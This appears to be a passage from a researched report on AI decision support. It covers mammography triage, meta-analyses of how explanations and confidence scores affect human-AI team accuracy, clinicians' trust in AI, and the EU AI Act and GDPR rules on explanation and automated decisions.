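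Both calculations may understate the loss because they count only the cancers that radiologists found while knowing that the AI considered the image safe. This knowledge may have affected detection in PRAIM. Among images that the AI classed as normal, radiologists found 13 cancers per 100,000 in the AI group and 23 per 100,000 in the other group. They spent a median of 16 seconds on images with the normal tag, compared with 30 seconds on those without a tag or warning. The difference in detection is based on only 45 cancers, the groups were not randomly assigned, and radiologists with AI actually recalled slightly more of these women. But if the tag did make them less careful, about 36 cancers would have gone unread instead of 20.

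A human reader also can't catch an AI error that the reader makes too. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* examined a sample containing 1,254 cancers. The AI's most confident misses were the 26 cancers to which it gave its lowest score. Radiologists had found three of these at screening but missed the other 23, which appeared later. Some of those may not have been visible on the mammogram at all.

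Newer software may not close this gap. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compares two versions of an AI, apparently the one used in MASAI. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For cancers that appeared between screenings, the figure stayed at about 45%.

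Trials haven't yet tested fully autonomous reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, with a plausible range of 93% to 104%. But radiologists also read the same images, so this figure shows what the AI would have found without them, not what happens when radiologists stop reading them. Health Education England's guidance for health workers on AI treats triage that leaves patients without human review as autonomous and high-risk, and the law may also limit such decisions.

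If nobody reads an image, the first sign of a missed cancer may be a lump or a finding on the next mammogram. Women who already have a lump need a separate route to a doctor, because the AI analyzes only the image. In MASAI's first 80,000 women, about a quarter of recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9 were due to symptoms they had reported.

Random checks are unlikely to find rare misses. If one low-risk image in 5,000 contains a cancer that a radiologist could find, a hospital that checked 1,000 such images would have an 82% chance of finding no cancers. Comparing the AI's scores with a cancer registry would reveal more of its misses, but only after months or years. Faults that affect many cases at once are easier to detect, but the checks that detect them would not find an individual cancer that the AI had confidently cleared. A sudden change in the pattern of scores can show that thresholds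 no longer fit, as in the British health service, and a check on the incoming data could have caught the zeros in Allegheny County.

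## What reviews and meta-analyses find across studies

Most experiments on explanations and confidence scores have been too small to support firm conclusions on their own. A meta-analysis averages results across many experiments, so it can detect an effect that each experiment was likely to miss. But opposite effects can cancel out in the average, for example if a display helps people when the AI is right and harms them when it is wrong.

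### How researchers combine results

Researchers measure performance in different ways, such as the share of correct diagnoses or the error in a price estimate. To combine the results, they convert each difference between two groups into a common unit, often Hedges' g:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ and M₂ are the groups' average scores, s is the standard deviation of individual scores within the groups, and J is a small-sample correction slightly below 1. By convention, a g of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

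*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) includes the income experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy. The nine people who saw feature weights averaged 65.5% accuracy, and the nine who saw only the AI's answer averaged 70%. The standard deviation was about 8.8 points, which gives a Hedges' g of −0.49. Because the groups were so small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from −1.43 to 0.45.

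The pooled effect is a weighted average of these values, and each one has this weight:

weight = 1 / (v + τ²)

The variance due to chance, v, shrinks as more people take part, and τ² measures how much the true effect varies between experiments. When τ² is large, big experiments lose much of their extra weight. In the analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, a comparison with 312 people had only about 3.5 times the weight of the one with 18.

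Even when results are converted to a common unit, g, they aren't fully comparable, because g depends on how much participants' scores vary. In the beer-review experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the AI's recommendations and confidence scores raised accuracy by seven points, a g of 1.19. In an experiment on guessing people's professions, AI help raised accuracy by almost nine points, but g was only 0.62 because participants' scores varied more.

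### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the broadest meta-analysis. It covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many experiments tested several displays or measures, so the meta-analysis includes 370 results.

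| Comparison | Pooled effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| – choosing or estimating an answer | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – creating something, such as a text | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

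People usually performed better with AI help than without it, but on average the person and AI together performed worse than whichever of the two performed better alone. The measured gain over people alone is probably too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers had selectively published favourable results for that comparison. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two.

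The results varied widely. About 98% of the variation in the second row reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular task. Much depended on whether the person or the AI was more accurate. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. If the AI is more accurate, that person will make the final decisions less accurate than the AI's own answers unless she can tell which answers to overrule.

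Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that where people were better than the AI, they were also better at knowing when to trust themselves. They cite the bird task used by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, where people alone got 81% right, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. But people also outperformed the AI on the satellite images in that experiment, and its advice made no significant difference there. Outperforming the AI doesn't seem to be enough for people to benefit from its advice, because the AI also has to be right on cases that people get wrong.

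### Explanations and confidence scores in the largest analysis

Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to how people and AI performed together. An earlier version of the paper, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), has a supplement with the averages, again measured against the better of the two:

| | Shown | Not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |
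| Confidence score | −0.12 (−0.31 to 0.07) | −0.29 (−0.50 to −0.08) |

On average, experiments with confidence scores did 0.17 better than those without, while experiments with explanations did 0.04 worse. If the averages in each row are independent, the plausible range is about −0.11 to 0.45 for the effect of confidence scores and −0.31 to 0.23 for explanations. The results slightly favour the 2022 proposal but are equally consistent with confidence scores having no effect.

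Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to put less emphasis on explanations and confidence scores, and more on the type of task and the division of labour. That is reasonable advice for raising average accuracy, but the analysis is a weak test of the two tools. It mostly compares different experiments, which also differed in their tasks, participants and AIs. Some displays included both an explanation and a confidence score, so they count in both rows. Average accuracy also doesn't measure calibrated reliance, so it would largely conceal a result like that of Khanna and colleagues, whose explanations helped medical students when the AI was right and harmed them when it was wrong.

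The analysis contains even less evidence on task allocation. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance, and their pooled effect was +0.22, with a range of −0.42 to 0.87. In one, physical therapists told an AI which features of a patient's movement mattered before it made its assessment. In another, people edited summaries that an AI had written, and the edited summaries were slightly worse than those people wrote alone. Only the third, by Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, had an AI pass individual cases to people. Together they reached 84% accuracy, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone.

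Johnson's average for adaptive automation comes from many more studies, but it can't be compared with the figures for explanations, which come from different tasks and baselines.

### What explanations add to the AI's answer

A fairer test of explanations compares people who see only the AI's answer with people who see the same answer and an explanation. Schemmer and colleagues found 11 such comparisons. Explanations improved performance by 0.07, with a range of −0.15 to 0.30, so they may have had no effect. People who saw explained advice did better than people who had no AI by 0.59. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the AI's answer.

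Schemmer and colleagues counted confidence scores as a kind of explanation, which could have affected the average, but only two of the 11 comparisons tested them, and both found almost no effect. Leaving those two out and keeping the other comparisons' weights unchanged gives an average of about 0.09. Results ranged from −0.55, for predicting whether defendants would reoffend, to +1.36, for choosing insulin doses. Only 15 people saw the explanations that produced the highest figure.

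Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, repeated this analysis with three times as many articles. Across 68 comparisons and about 7,700 participants, the added benefit of explanations was 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16), which is statistically significant but very small. If individual scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the benefit is less than one percentage point of accuracy. A single experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to detect it reliably.

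Even this may be too generous. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or the exclusion of many participants from the results. The weaker studies reported larger benefits:

| Risk of bias | Added benefit of explanations (g) |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

Explanations seem to have had a similarly small effect in most of these experiments, rather than large benefits on some tasks and harm on others. When Haag removed five unusual results, the average stayed at 0.10, and chance could account for all but 15% of the remaining variation. The effects of feature weights, similar examples and counterfactuals also didn't differ significantly. The large benefits that Vasconcelos and colleagues found on difficult mazes may therefore be uncommon, at least for the kinds of explanation researchers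 usually test.

In some of the experiments, the people without explanations still saw a confidence score. The 0.09 figure therefore partly measures what explanations add to confidence scores, as in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. It doesn't show which of the two works better alone.

### Explanations with feedback

Explanations may need time to work. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) checked whether participants in the 74 papers analysed by Vaccaro and colleagues could learn from experience. In the typical study, people judged 30 cases in one session, without practice and without being told which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with this feedback.

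| Explanations shown | Results | Together, against the better of the two (g) |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 24 | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

For displays with explanations, the data favoured an effect of feedback over no effect by about 21 to 1. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn to check the AI's reliability. For example, someone who repeatedly sees a heatmap and then the right diagnosis could learn what the heatmap tends to look like when the AI is wrong.

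This is the best evidence in the pooled studies that researchers have underestimated explanations, but it is still weak. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, and the positive figure comes from 24 results whose range includes zero. The classification is also uncertain, since Berger and colleagues count 172 results with explanations and the supplement has 142. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues later varied both feedback and explanations, and feedback had only a modest effect on accuracy. But their participants judged just 12 couples with the AI's help, which gave them little time to learn.

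If the finding holds up, it would complicate the 2022 proposal by Zerilli and his co-authors, who favoured feedback, among other tools, over explanations. Here, feedback helped most when combined with explanations. That would fit Lee and See's warning against basing trust on only one kind of information.

### Reviews of clinicians

Reviews of medical studies mostly count results instead of averaging them, because the studies differ too much. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten studies of how explanations affect clinicians' trust. Trust rose in five, didn't change in three, and could go either way in two, depending on the explanation. Clear and relevant explanations tended to raise trust, while complex or contradictory ones could lower it.

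This count weights the ten studies equally, although one included two doctors and another surveyed 295. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate or higher in every study. They also treated confidence scores as a type of explanation, so the count can't show whether clinicians trust confidence scores or explanations more.

Higher trust isn't necessarily an improvement. In one of the two studies with mixed results, doctors and pharmacists were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations didn't help them spot wrong recommendations. By contrast, in an X-ray experiment that the review lists as showing no effect on trust, annotations on the image made doctors without specialist training in radiology more accurate but not more confident.

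Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published up to October 2025. Of the 57 that measured trust, 28 reported that it increased. Only 11 reported trust that matched the AI's competence, and three of those also found problems such as over-reliance. Forty-one of the 57 studies used questionnaires or similar ratings, 17 recorded behaviour, and six used a measure of calibration. Because so few measured calibration, trust was not necessarily badly calibrated in the 46 studies that did not report such a match, and at least five of the 11 favourable reports must rest on less direct evidence.

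Explanations and displays of uncertainty had mixed effects. Of 53 studies that examined them, 38 reported benefits and 22 reported that some formats caused problems such as over-reliance or extra mental effort, so at least seven reported both. Strong and colleagues also classed 121 of the 140 studies as positive overall, but they didn't assess the risk of bias, and "positive" could mean that clinicians liked a system. Of 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 reported how the AI performed alone. Readers can't tell from the other 31 whether the clinicians improved on the AI or merely followed it.

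### How the choice of experiments affects the averages

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good, but AI alone did better than people alone in 249 of the 370 results that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. The AI's advantage probably favours explanations, because persuading people to agree with a more accurate AI tends to raise their accuracy. Confidence scores help less in these experiments, since people who doubt the AI may have no better answer.

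The short sessions probably put explanations at a disadvantage, if Berger and colleagues are right about feedback. They also put confidence scores at a disadvantage, since Li and Steyvers's participants learned to correct inflated scores only with repeated feedback. Small samples make real effects easy to miss and the largest published effects unreliable, but they don't in themselves favour either tool.

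Today's models far surpass most of the AIs in these experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues included nothing published after June 2023, and Rosenbacke and colleagues ended their search in March 2023. The explanations were also mostly of older kinds. Haag compared three types, none of which was a language model's comments on each possible answer. Such comments helped people with logic questions in the experiment by Cohen, Feng and colleagues. The averages may therefore understate how much a good written explanation can help. They may also understate the harm explanations can do, since a fluent argument for a wrong answer can be more persuasive than a heatmap.

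Better models also make average accuracy a less useful measure. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that keeping a person involved can be worthwhile if she prevents rare but very serious errors, even when the AI is more accurate overall. Suppose an AI is right on 99% of scans, and a new display doubles the share of its errors that radiologists correct, from 20% to 40%, without changing the results on scans the AI got right. Accuracy would rise by only 0.2 percentage points, far too little for any of these meta-analyses to detect.

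## What users say they want and what the law requires

Explanations have improved decisions only slightly on average, but people who use AI keep asking for them, and European law sometimes entitles people to them. Some of this demand comes from a belief that explanations make an AI more trustworthy. The rest comes from needs that have little to do with calibrating trust, such as a rejected loan applicant's need to know what she could dispute.

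### What raises trust ratings

In the vignette study *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, Ríos-Díaz asked 275 Spanish healthcare professionals to rate their trust in imagined AI systems. The descriptions differed in a few features, such as whether the system explained its output and how accurate it was said to be. Explainability had a large effect on trust (0.63) and stated accuracy had a small one (0.10).

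These ratings can't show whether trust was calibrated, because participants only imagined the system and had no right or wrong diagnoses to accept or reject. If a doctor rates a system with explanations 8 out of 10 and one without them 6, her extra trust applies to the system's wrong answers as well as its right ones. She may also be imagining clear, relevant explanations, which a real system might not provide.

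The gap between the two effects depends partly on how the descriptions differ. An explanation is usually either present or absent, but accuracy can vary by any amount. A rise from 85% to 90% would probably affect ratings less than a rise from 60% to 95%, so clinicians may care whether an AI is right even if accuracy has a small effect on their ratings.

Explanations may not raise trust when clinicians use a system instead of imagining one. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, clinicians' trust didn't differ significantly between a first version of the AI and three others with different levels of explanation. With every version, their trust was higher after using the system than before.

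Trust can also rise for reasons that don't reflect accuracy. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) found that doctors based their trust on how well an explanation matched medical knowledge, while lay people tended to rely on a score for how faithfully it represented the model. The doctors' approach would help them reject a heatmap that highlights the wrong organ, but not a wrong diagnosis with a medically sensible explanation.

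*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier studies, found that clinicians with more trust in AI consistently accepted more of its recommendations but often couldn't tell which were right. Explanations often raised trust in very accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones. That could help a hospital choose between two systems, but it doesn't help a doctor decide whether to believe the advice about a particular patient.

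### When people have to choose

People's stated preferences also depend on the question. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* cites a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, but the survey didn't ask whether they would accept lower accuracy in return. The paper also reports on two citizens' juries that considered this trade-off, and their views differed starkly from the physicians'. In a survey of American adults covered by Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026), respondents gave accuracy more weight than any other attribute, and having a clinician present made them 18.4% more likely to choose a visit that involved AI.

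A smaller Spanish study complicates Ríos-Díaz's result. For *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six healthcare professionals and collected questionnaires from 41. Clinical validation and algorithmic bias ranked above explainability as factors in trusting an AI. The participants still consistently wanted explanations, but as a tool for their own use. Cadena-Yanez and colleagues warn that their participants came mostly from one region and that the study may have attracted people already interested in AI.

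The two Spanish results could both be right. Clinicians may sincerely rank evidence of accuracy first and still respond more strongly to the promise of an explanation when they rate a system. A percentage in a description is also much weaker evidence than a clinical trial, so clinicians who respond little to the percentage may still care about trial results.

### When clinicians ask for explanations

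For *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic as they tried an AI on invented patient records. The AI used questionnaire answers to estimate which of four treatment programmes, such as those for depression or panic disorder, would suit a patient. It displayed how uncertain each estimate was and which answers counted for or against it.

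The psychologists valued both explanations and confidence information, especially when the display resembled the clinical scores they already used. They would rely on the AI only for low-risk work, such as screening patients before an interview, and they wanted safeguards for patients at risk of suicide. They also asked for continuing data on the AI's performance.

Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed 16 HIV care workers a mock-up of an AI that rates the risk of treatment failing to control the virus. The group included four physicians, as well as pharmacists, nurses and social workers. Their trust was conditional and developed over time, and they wanted explanations that would help them decide what to do. A social worker can't tell from a high risk score, a confidence score or a track record whether to arrange transport to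 the clinic or ask about side effects.

The researchers had filled in the risk levels in advance, so these weren't real predictions for the patients on the screen. The study can show what clinicians want from explanations, but not whether explanations would help them notice a wrong score.

The clinicians interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* wanted explanations for some decisions more than others. One nurse thought an alert about allocating a bed needed less explanation than a diagnosis of pneumonia, which might be confused with another lung disease. Two participants mentioned experience, and one of them said junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did.

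Clinicians have the most reason to want an explanation when the AI disagrees with them. A senior doctor said that after a plausible explanation, "obviously I would have to rethink". This is reasonable, but a persuasive explanation can also do the most damage during a disagreement. In the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, explanations of wrong advice did the most harm to students who had started out right.

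Clinicians may also need reasons to give other people. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* suggests that physicians may want to explain an AI's recommendation to a patient because they are accountable for the decision. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* notes that triage nurses may have to justify accepting or overriding an AI's advice. The AI's track record could sometimes provide that justification, since being often wrong about similar patients is a good reason to override it.

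### What else explanations are for

*Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) found that people posting online treated explanations as essential for checking outputs, finding errors and holding someone accountable. Some of these needs would remain even if confidence scores calibrated trust perfectly.

Suppose a bank rejects a loan application because of three missed payments that belong to someone else with the same name. If the bank tells the applicant only that its AI was 92% confident, she has nothing to contest. The AI's track record could support a broader complaint, such as that it often misjudges self-employed people, but it wouldn't reveal the mistake in her file. A routing rule could send her application to a loan officer, but he might repeat the mistake if he saw the same file. A faithful explanation would lead her to the false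 entry, and a copy of the data the bank used might too.

Engineers looking for faults in a model can use its track record to find where it fails and explanations to suggest why. For example, the heatmaps that highlighted bones could have suggested what was wrong with Jabbour and colleagues' biased pneumonia model. Confidence scores, and routing based on them, are less useful for this because a model can apply a bad rule with high confidence. Engineers have more time than doctors to study heatmaps, so explanations that didn't help doctors may still help engineers.

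**Accountability.** After a harmful decision, investigators need to know who made it, what the AI advised and what information each had. They could learn most of this without an explanation, from a log of the AI's inputs and output and the doctor's response. The AI's track record helps show whether the hospital had good reason to use it. A routing rule shows who handled the case, but if the AI cleared a scan alone, investigators would have to look at whoever approved the rule. An explanation can add the AI's reasons, though an unfaithful one could mislead investigators.

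### What European law requires

The European Union regulates AI decision support mainly through the AI Act of 2024 and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The AI Act's strictest rules cover two main groups of "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review, the group in Annex III includes AI for credit assessment, employment and education. The other group is AI in products, such as medical devices, that already come under the safety laws listed in Annex I.

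| Rule | What it mainly calls for | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | A track record | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Human oversight, with no particular display | The same dates |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation for the person affected | 2 August 2026 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on which decisions a computer can make alone | 25 May 2018 |

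None of these rules specifically requires a confidence score for each output, although showing one could help an organisation comply with Article 14.

Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The regulation also allows the European Commission to limit these requirements for AI in products where existing safety law gives at least the same protection.

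Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk system must tell the organisations that use it how accurate it is and what could reduce its accuracy. Where appropriate, the supplier must also state how well the system performs for particular groups of people, a form of local track record. The supplier has to provide information that helps explain outputs only where applicable. All of this goes to the organisation, such as a hospital, so a radiologist reading a scan of dense breast tissue may never see how accurate the AI is on such scans.

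Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, overrule them and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too much. But awareness may not be enough, since telling people that an AI was overconfident didn't significantly improve their decisions in a study by Li, Yang and colleagues. People also have to notice an AI's mistakes to overrule them, and the doctors studied by Vinas and colleagues often failed to notice them even after seeing dozens of patients' outcomes. A hospital could test its oversight more directly by measuring error recovery.

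Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It covers decisions that rely on most Annex III systems and seriously affect someone, even if a person made the final choice. The explanation goes to the person affected so that they can contest the decision, and isn't meant to help the AI's user calibrate reliance. A bank could give its loan officers only confidence scores and still owe a rejected applicant an explanation. Article 86 doesn't cover Annex I products, so a woman whose cancer a mammography AI missed would generally have no right to an explanation under it.

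The 2026 regulation didn't postpone the Article 86 right, but the right may have little practical effect for now because the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The European Union also exempts systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

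Article 22 of the GDPR applies most directly to task allocation. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent, with stricter conditions for health data. A routing rule that lets an AI decide such cases alone therefore has to fit one of these exceptions.

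The GDPR's rule on automated decisions may still apply when a person is added to the process but follows every score. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. In 2025, the court held that supplying a complex formula isn't enough, but that a counterfactual explanation, which tells someone how different data would have changed the result, might be enough.

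The EU is negotiating changes to the GDPR. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, dropped a proposed change to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital-rights group EDRi. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the Council agreed its position in October 2026 but still has to negotiate the final text, so the existing article remains in force.

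Where a contract or consent permits an automated decision, the person affected can still ask for a human to intervene. This works like deferral, except that the person triggers it, regardless of the AI's confidence, so it can catch confident errors that a routing rule would miss. But the person has to suspect a mistake. A rejected loan applicant knows there is a rejection to challenge, while a woman whose tumour the AI has missed probably doesn't know that anything is wrong.
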